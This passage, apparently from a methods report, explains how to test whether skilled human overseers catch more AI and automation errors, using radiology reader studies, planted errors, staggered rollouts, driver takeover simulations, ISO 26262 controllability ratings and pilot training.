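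The audit describes the situation in 2016. A new rule, which airlines had to follow by 2019, added training in hand-flying arrivals and departures and in dealing with the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which iced-up sensors can cause. These drills should help if they are not too predictable. A 2013 NASA study cited in the audit found that responses practised in scripted training may not carry over to real flights.

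### Matching the remedy to the weakness

The table sets out which of the operator's qualities each remedy is likely to change.

| Remedy | Skill | Judgement | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with visible failures | No measured effect | Lower trust in the function that failed | More checking, mainly for the kind of failure practised |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Regular unaided practice | Mixed results | A closer look at every case |
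| Leaving cases to the AI | No longer needed for those cases | No longer needed for those cases | No longer needed for those cases |
| Minimum recent practice | Probably slower decline | No direct effect | No direct effect |

None of these remedies gives operators more time or authority, so they would do little to help the overseers who had 15 seconds per answer. Some failures need a different remedy. For example, driver monitoring can prompt a driver to look at the road, but it cannot make them brake for an obstacle they expect the car to handle.

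One remedy can also undermine another. If a hospital leaves nearly all X-rays for one finding to the AI, its radiologists will get little practice at reading them and may be unable to take over when the AI is unavailable. As a stopgap during such an outage, staff whose skill has faded could reject work more readily. In Gan and Gan's model, they would catch 51% of errors instead of 22% if they rejected 20% of sound work rather than 5%. Somebody would then have to redo or recheck the rejected sound work.

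## How could the claim be tested in a hospital?

Before a hospital pays for training, selection or a new interface, it needs to know whether its operators' skill changes what happens to patients when the AI errs. The claim that oversight depends on the operator is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. A testable version is:

*The effect of AI on errors that matter to patients differs with the operator's measured unaided skill or judgement, and differs most on cases the AI gets wrong.*

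Errors that matter to patients include a missed cancer that needed treatment and a false alarm that leads to a biopsy. A disagreement over the exact size of a harmless nodule would not count.

### What would refute it

The claim is about how much AI changes radiologists' error rates. If AI raised every radiologist's error rate by the same amount, the claim would be false, but patients would still be better off with the more skilled radiologists. Researchers should therefore report both the final error rate and the change AI caused.

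They also have to choose in advance whether to measure the loss of accuracy in percentage points or as a share of right answers. In the Swedish eardrum study, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of the most experienced doctors by 20 percentage points and that of the students by 18, but the doctors lost a smaller share of their right answers (36% against 51%). Someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could argue either that experience protects against wrong advice or that it does not. Percentage points are the better choice for a hospital, because they translate directly into numbers of patients.

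A result that is not statistically significant doesn't by itself refute the claim. Suppose researchers decide beforehand that, on cases with wrong advice, a gap of less than 10 points between more and less skilled radiologists is too small to matter. An estimated gap of 1 point with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 7 would then count against the claim, because the whole interval lies within 10 points of zero. The same estimate with an interval from −12 to 14 would be inconclusive. If AI errors harmed skilled radiologists' work more than that of less skilled ones, the claim would be true, but skill would not be protecting patients as hoped.

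### One study in detail

The following design would test the statement with 120 radiologists and scans for which a biopsy or long follow-up has established the diagnosis.

In the first stage, each radiologist reads 200 scans without AI and gives a probability of disease for each. From these readings, the researchers measure how much disease each radiologist finds, how many false alarms they raise and how well calibrated they are. Calibration is only part of judgement, so the researchers could add a block of scans read with AI advice to measure how well each radiologist tells wrong AI outputs from right ones (*d′*). The researchers do not reuse any of these scans.

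The second stage uses 200 new scans in 20 sets of ten. Each radiologist reads ten sets without AI, nine with correct AI advice, and one with wrong AI advice. The researchers rotate the sets so that every scan appears in all three conditions.

| Condition | Scans per radiologist | Radiologists per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 60 |
| Right advice | 90 | 54 |
| Wrong advice | 10 | 6 |

Because each radiologist sees every scan only once, nobody can remember an earlier reading. Half the radiologists start with the AI and half without it, so practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. The rotation also avoids a weakness of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the scans with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

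The AI is wrong on 10% of the scans it comments on. That is still more often than a hospital would like, but a much lower rate would leave too few errors to analyse. The researchers should also mix the wrong outputs in at random and not say how many there are.

Randomising whether the advice is right means inventing errors for scans that the software would have read correctly. Real errors may be more common with unusual patients or poor images, which radiologists also find difficult. A separate set of scans that the software did misread would show whether the results also apply to real errors, though randomisation would no longer balance the difficulty of the scans.

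To analyse the scans read without AI and those with wrong advice, the researchers could fit this model:

log-odds of an error = *a* + *bW* + *gS* + *k*(*W* × *S*) + *r* + *q*

*W* is 1 for wrong advice and 0 for no AI, and *S* is the radiologist's skill from the first stage. The term *r* accounts for how error-prone a particular radiologist is, and *q* for how difficult a particular scan is. The coefficient *k* measures how the effect of wrong advice changes with skill. The fitted results are in log-odds, so the researchers would convert them to percentage points before comparing them with the 10-point limit. They would fit a second model for right advice in the same way.

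Treating *r* and *q* as random effects means regarding these radiologists and scans as samples from larger populations, so the confidence interval allows for the somewhat different results that other radiologists and scans would have given. Variation between cases can be considerable. In *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making*, an evaluation of AI and doctors on eye cases, differences between cases accounted for 28% of the variance in ratings of the diagnoses. The model should also let radiologists vary in how strongly wrong advice affects them. Otherwise, the estimate of *k* would look more precise than it is.

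### Why weak readers appear to improve

Using separate scans in the first stage helps prevent chance from being mistaken for an effect of AI. Suppose 100 radiologists are all right 80% of the time in the long run, and AI has no effect on them. Each reads 50 scans without AI and 50 with it. Chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the quarter who score lowest without AI average about 73%. The same radiologists average about 80% with AI, because their bad luck on the first 50 scans doesn't carry over. They seem to have gained seven points, and the highest-scoring quarter seem to have lost seven.

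This is regression to the mean, which happens because the same unlucky readings lower measured skill and raise measured improvement. Real differences in skill weaken the effect but do not remove it. If true accuracy varied between radiologists with a standard deviation of 5 points, each extra point of unaided accuracy would still appear to reduce the gain by 0.56 points, even if the AI did nothing.

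Yu and colleagues produced a false link by using the same X-rays to measure both unaided error and improvement. Each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points more improvement.

Setting aside enough scans for a separate test is expensive, and existing datasets may not contain enough. Martin used a leave-one-case-out method instead. To study a radiologist's gain on one case, Martin calculated ability and calibration from that radiologist's unaided readings of all the other cases. An unlucky unaided reading can still inflate the gain on that case, but it no longer lowers the skill score the gain is compared with. Martin repeated this for each case, so every reading was used.

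Leave-one-out scores can bias the results. A radiologist who gets 40 of 50 scans right has a leave-one-out score of 40/49 (81.6%) for each scan they got wrong and 39/49 (79.6%) for each one they got right. Each radiologist's higher score therefore goes with the scans that have the most room for improvement. This effect cancels out when the analysis pools all radiologists' readings, as Martin's does, but not fully in a model with a separate term for each radiologist, such as *r* above. In such a model, it could make skilled readers appear to gain more than they do. Studies should use separate baseline scans where possible.

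Even a separate test measures skill imperfectly. With 200 scans, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points. If true accuracy varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 5 points, about a quarter of the variation in their scores is noise. The estimated link between skill and gain would be about a quarter too weak unless the analysis corrected for this noise, as Yu and colleagues did.

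### How many radiologists does the study need?

The simplest analysis splits the radiologists into a more skilled and a less skilled group and compares their average gains. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 *s*²/δ²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the gains within a group. If gains vary with *s* = 5 points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points, they need 15.7 × 25/9, or about 44 radiologists per group. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take 393 per group.

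Researchers often find it easier to add patients than radiologists, but adding patients helps only up to a point. The standard deviation *s* reflects both real differences between radiologists and chance in each radiologist's score, and more scans reduce only the chance. The table assumes that true gains vary by 3 points within each group and that radiologists are right about 80% of the time.

| Scans per radiologist, with AI and again without | Standard deviation of measured gains | Radiologists needed per group |
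|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 72 |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 44 |
| 400 | 4.1 points | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 22 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 16 |

With ten radiologists per group, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 3.8 points, even if each radiologist read a million scans. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, derive the same kind of limit for trials that randomise groups of patients. Their example is a trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. If outcomes among women under the same team are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.07), the trial could not reliably detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, however many women each team recruited. The smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 12 points.

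Researchers can more easily make up for having few participants by running more trials with each if they want to know only whether an effect exists on average. *How Many Participants?*, an article on reaction-time experiments, cites work by Baker and others on a large effect of attention. About 20 people doing 10 trials each were enough to detect it, and so were 8 people doing 50 trials each. A study of eight radiologists might likewise detect a large average effect of AI, but it could not show how that effect depends on skill.

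Performance on cases with wrong advice is the hardest to measure because each radiologist sees only ten of them in the design above. Chance alone gives each person's score on these cases a standard error of about 16 points. With 60 radiologists per group, and allowing for the imperfect skill test, the design could detect a difference of about 10 points in the effect of wrong advice and about 4 points in the overall gain. This would be enough to detect a strong protective effect, like the one among the breast-imaging residents, but not the two-point gap in the eardrum study.

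Few existing studies come close to what this test requires. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 articles from their review because they had too few participants, usually fewer than 30 clinicians. The 45 studies they kept had a median of 86, about as many as the simple example above requires, but only 13 analysed right and wrong advice separately.

### Testing good, mediocre and poor advice

In a much larger study, described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient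 would soon need emergency care, the AI's notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

The researchers measured performance by how much more concern participants showed for patients heading for an emergency than for other patients. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

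The measure can fall by more than 100% because it is the gap between two ratings. If people without AI give emergencies an average of 7 and stable patients an average of 4, the gap is 3. An improvement of 60% would widen it to 4.8. A fall of 100% would mean that they no longer distinguish the two kinds of patient, and a fall of 120% would mean that they worry slightly more about the stable patients.

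An average over all patients would conceal this harm. If the AI improved nurses' performance by 60% for the 95% of patients where it was very accurate, and reduced it by 110% for the 5% where it was very misleading, average performance would still rise by about 51%, even though nurses could no longer tell which patients in the 5% were in danger.

Adding the explanatory notes to the AI's percentage made no significant difference to the results, even when the data in the notes contradicted the prediction. Morey and colleagues also found that the algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom nurses assessed easily without it, and that nurses misjudged those patients when it gave misleading predictions.

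The study is strong evidence that a test needs poor advice as well as good, but it provides little evidence about whether skill protects people from the harm of wrong predictions. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to compare with the students, and the published accounts do not relate that harm to each person's measured skill. The study also included only ten patients, so even with 462 participants it cannot show how nurses would respond to other kinds of patient.

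According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), Morey and colleagues conclude from their results that hospitals should, at minimum, evaluate people and AI together, and do so with strong, mediocre and weak AI performance. Comparing results across that range would show at what point the AI stops helping and starts doing harm. To test the claim at the start of this section, a hospital would also have to plot the results separately for more and less skilled nurses.

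### Planting errors on a test bench

Hospitals can run smaller versions of such a test before installing software. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested software that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer automatically once a user has entered the dose and the safety margin around the target. They planted user errors by entering a wrong dose or margin for five of 20 patients. The software used these values as entered, and five medical physicists were then asked to review all the plans.

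The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never rejected a right one. Margins were much harder to judge. Two physicists did not comment on margins, so they missed all four wrong ones. The other three caught all four but also flagged many correct margins, as the table shows.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged, out of 16 | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
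| A | 4 | 14 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 11 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 1.6 |

A test that counted only caught errors would give all three a perfect score, but A could barely tell wrong margins from right ones. Four errors are far too few for a reliable *d′*, and all five physicists worked at one institution. Their experience ranged from three months to ten years and made no visible difference to whether they caught the margin errors. The two who missed them all may have been able to measure a margin. One of them began to flag margins in a later round, after someone had drawn attention to the problem.

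A tester should also record what operators notice. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* reports an earlier experiment in which one radiation therapist described every planted fault aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all the scans. A tester who recorded only the approvals would have concluded that this therapist missed every fault.

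Regulation does not yet specify how to run such tests. Court and colleagues tested software whose designers had followed IEC 62366, an international usability standard for medical devices, and had tested the interface extensively with users. That design work can reduce wrong entries, but it does not establish that a second person will catch those that remain. The EU's AI Act sets no test of overseers' competence. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers training, proficiency and continuing evaluation. In their AI Frontiers essay, Morey and colleagues argue that neither the framework nor Article 14 of the AI Act addresses how AI changes people's decisions.

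### Planting errors in live work

People on a test bench know they are being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how much this can matter in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed only 12%.

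Cancer was present in about 1% of the mammograms during live work and in half of those in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to this. When disease is rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report it. The false-alarm rate was 20% in live work and 27% in the laboratory, which fits that explanation, although the difference was not statistically significant. Other differences between a clinic and a laboratory could have contributed, but Evans and colleagues doubt that the radiologists tried less hard when they believed the patients were real.

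The planted cases in that study were cancers, not AI errors. But if radiologists also miss AI errors more often when those errors are rare, a laboratory test in which the AI is often wrong will overstate how many errors the same radiologists would catch at work.

The study also shows how to protect patients. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, and an ethics board had approved the plan. The researchers gave the old scans invented names and numbers, and kept the results out of official records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted scan, the system revealed that it was a test, so nobody tried to call in the invented patient. The radiologists read screening scans in batches, hours or days after the examination, so a few extra scans did not delay urgent care.

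A hospital that wants to plant AI errors should attach the wrong output to an old scan. Changing the AI's output for a current patient would be dangerous, because a radiologist who missed the planted error could send that patient home untreated. Someone outside the reading team should keep a list of every planted scan and remove any that remain in the system. In emergency work, where each extra scan delays a real patient, the hospital may have to use a test bench instead.

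Keeping the error rate realistic limits how much a hospital can learn about one person. A radiologist who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. If she catches 80 of 100, the margin shrinks to about 8 points. But if she reads 5,000 scans a year with an AI that errs on 1% of them, she meets about 50 real errors a year. Planting 100 more in a year would triple the error rate and might make her unusually suspicious. Planting 20 a year would raise it only to 1.4%, but reaching 100 planted errors would take five years, during which her skill could change.

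Comparing groups of radiologists is easier than ranking individuals, and more useful for testing the claim. If 44 more skilled and 44 less skilled radiologists each encounter 20 planted errors, the hospital can estimate the difference between the groups' catch rates to within about 6 points, assuming that true catch rates vary by 10 points within each group.

The hospital should also plant old scans with correct AI outputs, to measure needless overrides. Gan and Gan calculate that in a test with 100 errors, raising the number of correct cases from 100 to 400 cuts the standard error of *d′* from about 0.25 to 0.16. Extra correct cases are also less likely to arouse suspicion than extra errors.

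### Natural experiments

Some hospitals already hold data that researchers could use to test the claim without planting errors. In many emergency departments, whichever radiologist is on duty reads the patient's scan. Among patients who arrive at the same hospital at about the same time, this assigns patients to radiologists almost at random, so differences between radiologists' results are likely to reflect the radiologists and not their patients.

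A hypothetical example shows how such data can reveal differences in skill. Radiologist A diagnoses pneumonia in 10% of patients and misses it in 2%, while radiologist B diagnoses it in 12% and misses it in 3%. A more lenient criterion alone can't explain B's results, because it would make B miss fewer cases than A. Since both see the same kinds of patient, B must also be diagnosing pneumonia in more patients who don't have it, so B is worse at telling who has pneumonia and who doesn't.

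Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes a study by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu that used the nearly random assignment of cases to radiologists in 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between radiologists in missed pneumonia, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. This is good evidence that radiologists' skill matters to patients, but the study did not examine AI advice.

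Researchers can test what AI changes by using a staggered rollout, in which some sites receive the software earlier than others. They compare the change at sites that have just received it with the change over the same months at sites still waiting. The figures below are invented.

| Missed clots per 1,000 scans | Sites that receive AI | Sites still waiting | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
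| More skilled radiologists | 12, then 10 | 12, then 11.5 | −1.5 |
| Less skilled radiologists | 20, then 15 | 20, then 19 | −4.0 |

Here AI prevents 2.5 more missed clots per 1,000 scans among less skilled operators than among more skilled ones. To keep regression to the mean from distorting this result, the researchers would have to measure skill on scans taken earlier than the "before" period.

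The embolism study has suitable data because its eight sites received the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use this staggered rollout and the assignment of patients to estimate how AI affects radiologists' skill, their readiness to diagnose and their patients' health.

Both methods rest on assumptions that can fail. Assignment is not random if a hospital sends difficult scans to its best radiologists, or if patients at night are sicker and some radiologists work mainly at night. Researchers can check for this by comparing patients' ages, symptoms and test results across radiologists within the same site and shift, though no check can rule out a difference that nobody recorded. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected 60 such variables and consider random assignment more plausible for emergency patients. *Variation in Physician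 Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* relies on the same assumption for patients with minor injuries. The radiologist must also affect the patient only by reading the scan, which is doubtful if the best radiologists tend to work alongside the best emergency doctors.

Comparing sites in a staggered rollout assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the AI. In the embolism data, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the AI to 75% afterwards, and the average radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. The number of radiologists signing reports fell from 309 to 187. The pandemic began between the first installations and the later ones. If these changes affected some sites more than others, researchers would wrongly attribute their effects to the AI. Sites that already have the software are also poor controls for those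 that get it later, because radiologists may still be changing how they use it. In the embolism study, radiologists' rejection rate fell for two years.

Cases the AI gets wrong are particularly hard to study in natural experiments, because nobody has randomised the advice. One solution is to run the software on scans from before it was introduced and find those it would have misread. Researchers could then compare how often radiologists of similar skill missed such cases before and after the AI was introduced. They would still need an independent diagnosis for every patient, because if doctors order follow-up tests mainly when the radiologist or the AI reports a problem, the records will leave out many of the errors that both made.

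## How could the claim be tested on roads and in cockpits?

A hospital can test radiologists by adding old scans with wrong AI outputs to their work, because a missed error harms no patient. Nobody can safely make a car steer towards a lorry on a public motorway to see whether the driver reacts. Waiting for real failures is slow, because a driver may cover tens of thousands of kilometres without meeting a serious one. A driver has only seconds to respond to a failure, so a test has to record when people act as well as what they decide.

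Each driver can also be surprised by a failure only once in an experiment, whereas a radiologist can judge ten wrong outputs. Wickens calls this first failure a "black swan" because people do not expect it to happen to them.

For transport, the claim to test is that operators with more measured manual skill avoid more harm when the automation fails.

### Controllability ratings

Carmakers already have to estimate how well drivers would cope with a fault. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, engineers rate each dangerous fault on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the people involved could avoid harm by reacting in time. Class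 C2 means that at least 90% of drivers could usually avoid harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. C1 requires at least 99%, and C3 covers faults that fewer than 90% could control.

Together, the three ratings determine the safety level the system must meet, from A to D, with D the strictest. The table shows the levels for faults that could kill. "QM" means ordinary quality management is enough.

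| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (E4) | B | C | D |
| Medium (E3) | A | B | C |
| Low (E2) | QM | A | B |

If drivers are rated one class better at coping, the car's electronics can meet a standard one level lower. An optimistic rating of drivers therefore leads to a less demanding design.

The rating can depend more on attention than on skill. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) rated a fault in which a partly automated car suddenly stops steering without warning. They gave it level B if the driver is engaged and level D if not. A fault that steers the car out of its lane got level D whether or not the driver is engaged.

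The standard also leaves out many of the failures that drivers have to catch. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) limits this part of ISO 26262 to malfunctions and excludes the system's normal performance. A cruise control designed to ignore some stationary vehicles at high speed, like the one in the BlueCruise crashes, has not malfunctioned when it ignores one. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such limits (ISO, 2022). The two kinds of failure can look the same to the driver, so one experiment could serve both standards.

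### How many drivers must cope?

Suppose a carmaker tests *n* drivers and all of them avoid the crash. If the true share of drivers who can cope is *p*, the chance of this result is *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

The table gives the bound for several test sizes, and the chance that a car would pass if 99% or 99.9% of drivers could really cope.

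| Drivers tested, none of whom may fail | Lower bound | Chance of passing if 99% can cope | Chance of passing if 99.9% can cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 82% | 98% |
| 29 | 90% | 75% | 97% |
| 59 | 95% | 55% | 94% |
| 299 | 99% | 5% | 74% |

*Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (Weitzel, 2013) describes a 2009 European code of practice that accepts a test in which all 20 drivers succeed as evidence for a C2 controllability rating. That result shows only that at least 86% of drivers can cope, but C2 requires 90%. C1 requires 99%, which takes 299 drivers without a failure to prove, and a car that only just deserved the rating would fail that test 95% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of drivers needed to 46 for C2 and 473 for C1.

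Because of these numbers, carmakers commonly rely on expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compared the ratings of 15 experts with the judgements of 49 ordinary drivers in seven simulated scenarios. Such a comparison can show whether experts and drivers find the same situations critical, but researchers would have to compare the experts' ratings with crashes to show that experts can predict how many drivers would crash.

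The zero-failure test also does not measure skill. If all 59 drivers cope, the carmaker learns that the situation is easy, but not whether skilled drivers would do better in a harder one. To test the claim, researchers need a situation in which some drivers fail and others do not.

### Who takes part

The formula assumes that the people tested resemble the people who will use the car. In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 volunteers supervised a simulated car that failed without warning. They were 23 to 42 years old, had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year, and reported no neurological or motor impairments. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), the 41 participants came from a university and had an average age of 23. Neither sample can show how a 75-year-old or someone driving home after a night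 shift would respond.

Volunteers are also more alert than many drivers on the road. They know that someone is watching, are usually rested and sober, and are not in a hurry. Suppose that 99% of attentive drivers can avoid a crash but only 60% of inattentive ones can, and that drivers are inattentive 20% of the time. A test with attentive volunteers would suggest class C1, but only about 91% of drivers on the road would avoid the crash, which is C2. For a potentially fatal fault with high exposure, the system should then meet level C instead of level B.

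ISO 26262 assumes a driver in good condition, as Weitzel notes. EUCAR (2022), a later code of practice from the European car industry, covers cars that let the driver stop watching the road until the car requests a takeover. It advises developers to consider whether a driver who is older, ill or motion-sick could still control the car after a failure, and to consider age, gender, background and experience with automation when they choose people for tests. A carmaker that followed this advice would still have to decide how many drunk, tired or distracted drivers to represent, and could not ethically recreate all of those conditions at full strength in a laboratory.

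### A simulator experiment

Many experiments on silent failures expose each participant to several, which yields more data per person but means the failures no longer come as a surprise. In *From Awareness to Intent*, every driver met six failures. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car headed for a motorcycle in every automated drive, and the experimenters had warned participants that it "may falsely detect objects, potentially leading to collisions".

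These experiments cannot measure complacency after months of trouble-free driving, because a driver who has just met two failures will probably watch for a third. They are better suited to comparing displays, which was Wang and colleagues' aim. Their study found that highlighting the objects the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while showing the car's planned path increased their trust more.

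An experiment on skill and attention could have three stages. On the first day, participants drive a simulator by hand. They brake for sudden hazards, steer around obstacles and recover from a skid, and the researchers score their manual skill on time to collision and lane deviation. These hazards should differ from the later failure, so that participants don't learn what to expect.

A week or more later, participants supervise partial automation that works perfectly for several long drives. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator studies in which, after less than an hour of automated driving, drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than when driving by hand. At 110 km/h, the car travels another 24 to 46 metres in that time. But a few hours cannot reproduce a year of ownership, so the researchers could also recruit people who use such a system every day.

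Finally, the automation fails once, without an alarm. For example, it does not slow down for a stationary car that has been in view for ten seconds. The researchers randomly assign drivers to one of three conditions:

- the usual monitoring, which gives an alert after five seconds of looking away
- stricter monitoring, which also adds up short looks away
- a prompt to look at the road just as the stationary car comes into view.

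All drivers in the third group should get the same prompt at random moments during the earlier drives. Otherwise the prompt would warn them that something was wrong.

The table shows invented results, based on the assumption that 95% of the more skilled drivers and 80% of the less skilled avoid a crash if they notice the obstacle in time.

| Condition | Notice in time | More skilled drivers who avoid a crash | Less skilled drivers who avoid a crash |
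|---|---|---|---|
| Usual monitoring | 60% | 57% | 48% |
| Stricter monitoring | 80% | 76% | 64% |
| Prompt to look at the road | 95% | 90% | 76% |

Here both skill and attention matter, but stricter monitoring helps the less skilled drivers more than greater skill would (16 points versus 9). If only attention mattered, the two groups would do equally well in each condition, and if only skill mattered, the conditions would make no difference.

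The effect of skill is easiest to detect when drivers are already looking at the road. With the usual monitoring, the study would need about 480 drivers in each skill group for an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point gap. With the prompt, the gap is 14 points and about 105 drivers per group would be enough. Comparing usual with stricter monitoring would take about 120 drivers for each. These samples are far larger than those in most simulator studies because each driver is surprised only once.

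Eye tracking would help explain individual crashes. A driver who never looked at the stationary car failed to pay attention. One who looked at it for two seconds and did nothing may have expected the automation to brake, which is an error of judgement, or may have looked without taking it in. A driver who braked or swerved but still crashed may have lacked skill, or may have noticed the car too late for anyone to avoid it. Researchers should therefore compare skilled and less skilled drivers who had the same time left when they first responded.

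A driver who takes over quickly may not take over well. Brewer and colleagues cite a study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning sound or vibration, but they also cite others in which drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention to the road.

The researchers can still use failures after the first one. A driver who crashes the first time but then avoids five similar obstacles probably had the skill all along. Practice may account for part of the improvement, so the manual test from the first day remains the better measure of skill.

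Pilots are harder to surprise because they expect failures whenever they enter a training simulator. An airline could schedule a session as navigation practice and make the airspeed readings fail during an uneventful cruise. Afterwards, the researchers should ask the pilots whether they had suspected anything, and separately analyse the results of those who had.

### From the simulator to the road

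A simulator can show an effect in the same direction as on the road but of a different size. Comparing skilled and less skilled drivers mainly requires the right direction, while a controllability class depends on the actual percentage. If a simulator made every driver 10 points worse, its results could still support the claim about skill but would give the car the wrong rating.

Some evidence suggests that the direction of effects seen in simulators carries over to real driving. In the simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, drivers responded more slowly after longer looks away from the road. The NTSB cites studies by Klauer and others (2010) and by Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan (2012) that link doing other things while driving to a higher risk of crashing. But these findings concern distraction, and do not show that a driver's skill score in a simulator predicts how well they would handle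 a real failure.

The size is less certain and could be overestimated or underestimated. Drivers may take less care in a simulator because a crash hurts nobody, or more care because they know an experimenter is watching.

Researchers can add realism by testing on a closed track. Weitzel points out that the test can stop at the last moment when the driver could still have avoided a collision, so no real collision is needed. In the earlier takeover example, that moment comes 75 metres before the obstacle if braking is the only way to avoid it. The track's safety system can then take over. Soft targets that deform on impact allow the test to run longer, but they look less like real vehicles.

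Tests in real traffic can cover ordinary supervision but not staged failures. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* describes a way to let people experience simulated hands-free driving on real roads early in a system's development. The method could show whether drivers look away as often on the road as they do in a simulator.

The most direct check would randomly assign drivers of known skill to a simulator or a track and give both groups the same failure.

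### Data from ordinary driving and flying

In naturalistic driving studies, researchers put cameras and sensors in people's own cars and record them for months. Drivers soon get used to the cameras, and the failures are real but rare. If a serious silent failure happens once in 100,000 km, 300 drivers each covering 15,000 km a year would together meet about 45 in a year. If they caught 90%, they would miss only four or five, too few to compare drivers by skill.

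Telemetry, the data that cars send to their makers, covers many more kilometres. At the same failure rate, 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 km a year with the automation on would have 10,000 failures a year. These would be hard to find because drivers also take over for many harmless reasons, such as leaving the motorway. Engineers would have to replay the sensor data to work out what the car would have done without the takeover. They would also have to replay a random sample of drives without a takeover, to find errors that the driver missed but that did no harm.

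Telemetry does not measure manual skill either. A carmaker could invite a random sample of owners to take a simulator test and, with their consent, link the scores to their driving data. EUCAR already asks developers to check after launch whether automation has reduced drivers' skill or led to misuse. Repeating the test after two years would help answer that, provided similar drivers without automation took it too.

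Carmakers can also run randomised experiments through software updates, giving half of the cars stricter driver monitoring and leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose cars have one relevant crash per million kilometres with the automation on, and stricter monitoring prevents a fifth of them. To detect this, the experiment would need about 350 crashes among the cars with existing monitoring, or roughly 35,000 cars in each group driving 10,000 km each over a year. If near misses were 50 times as common, researchers could count those instead and need only 700 cars per group, but this works only if preventing near misses also prevents crashes.

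Such an experiment would show how monitoring affects the average driver. To test the claim about skill, the carmaker would also have to compare that effect between drivers with high and low test scores, which would require more cars. If skill matters, the more skilled drivers should crash less often under both versions, and the gap might widen under stricter monitoring, as it did in the invented simulator results.

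Airliners record far more data than most cars, including speed, altitude, control inputs and whether the autopilot is on. An airline could use these data to measure how much each pilot flies by hand and how quickly pilots correct a departure from the planned path. To test whether practice improves the response to a failure, it could randomly assign some pilots to hand-fly four extra arrivals a month in good weather, then give both groups an unannounced instrument failure at their next simulator session. Random assignment would separate the effect of practice from pilots' own choices about how much to hand-fly. The simulator would need eye tracking because flight data do not show where pilots were looking.

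### What crash reports leave out

Using crash reports is cheaper than any of these methods, but the reports count only the errors that operators failed to stop. Suppose two car models each have ten crashes after automation errors. Drivers of the first model prevented 990 other crashes, and drivers of the second prevented 90. The first group caught 99% of the errors and the second caught 90%, but the crash reports would show ten crashes for each model.

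The reports are also incomplete. US carmakers have to report a crash to NHTSA if partial automation was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for instance if someone died or an airbag deployed, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when investigators contacted the company.

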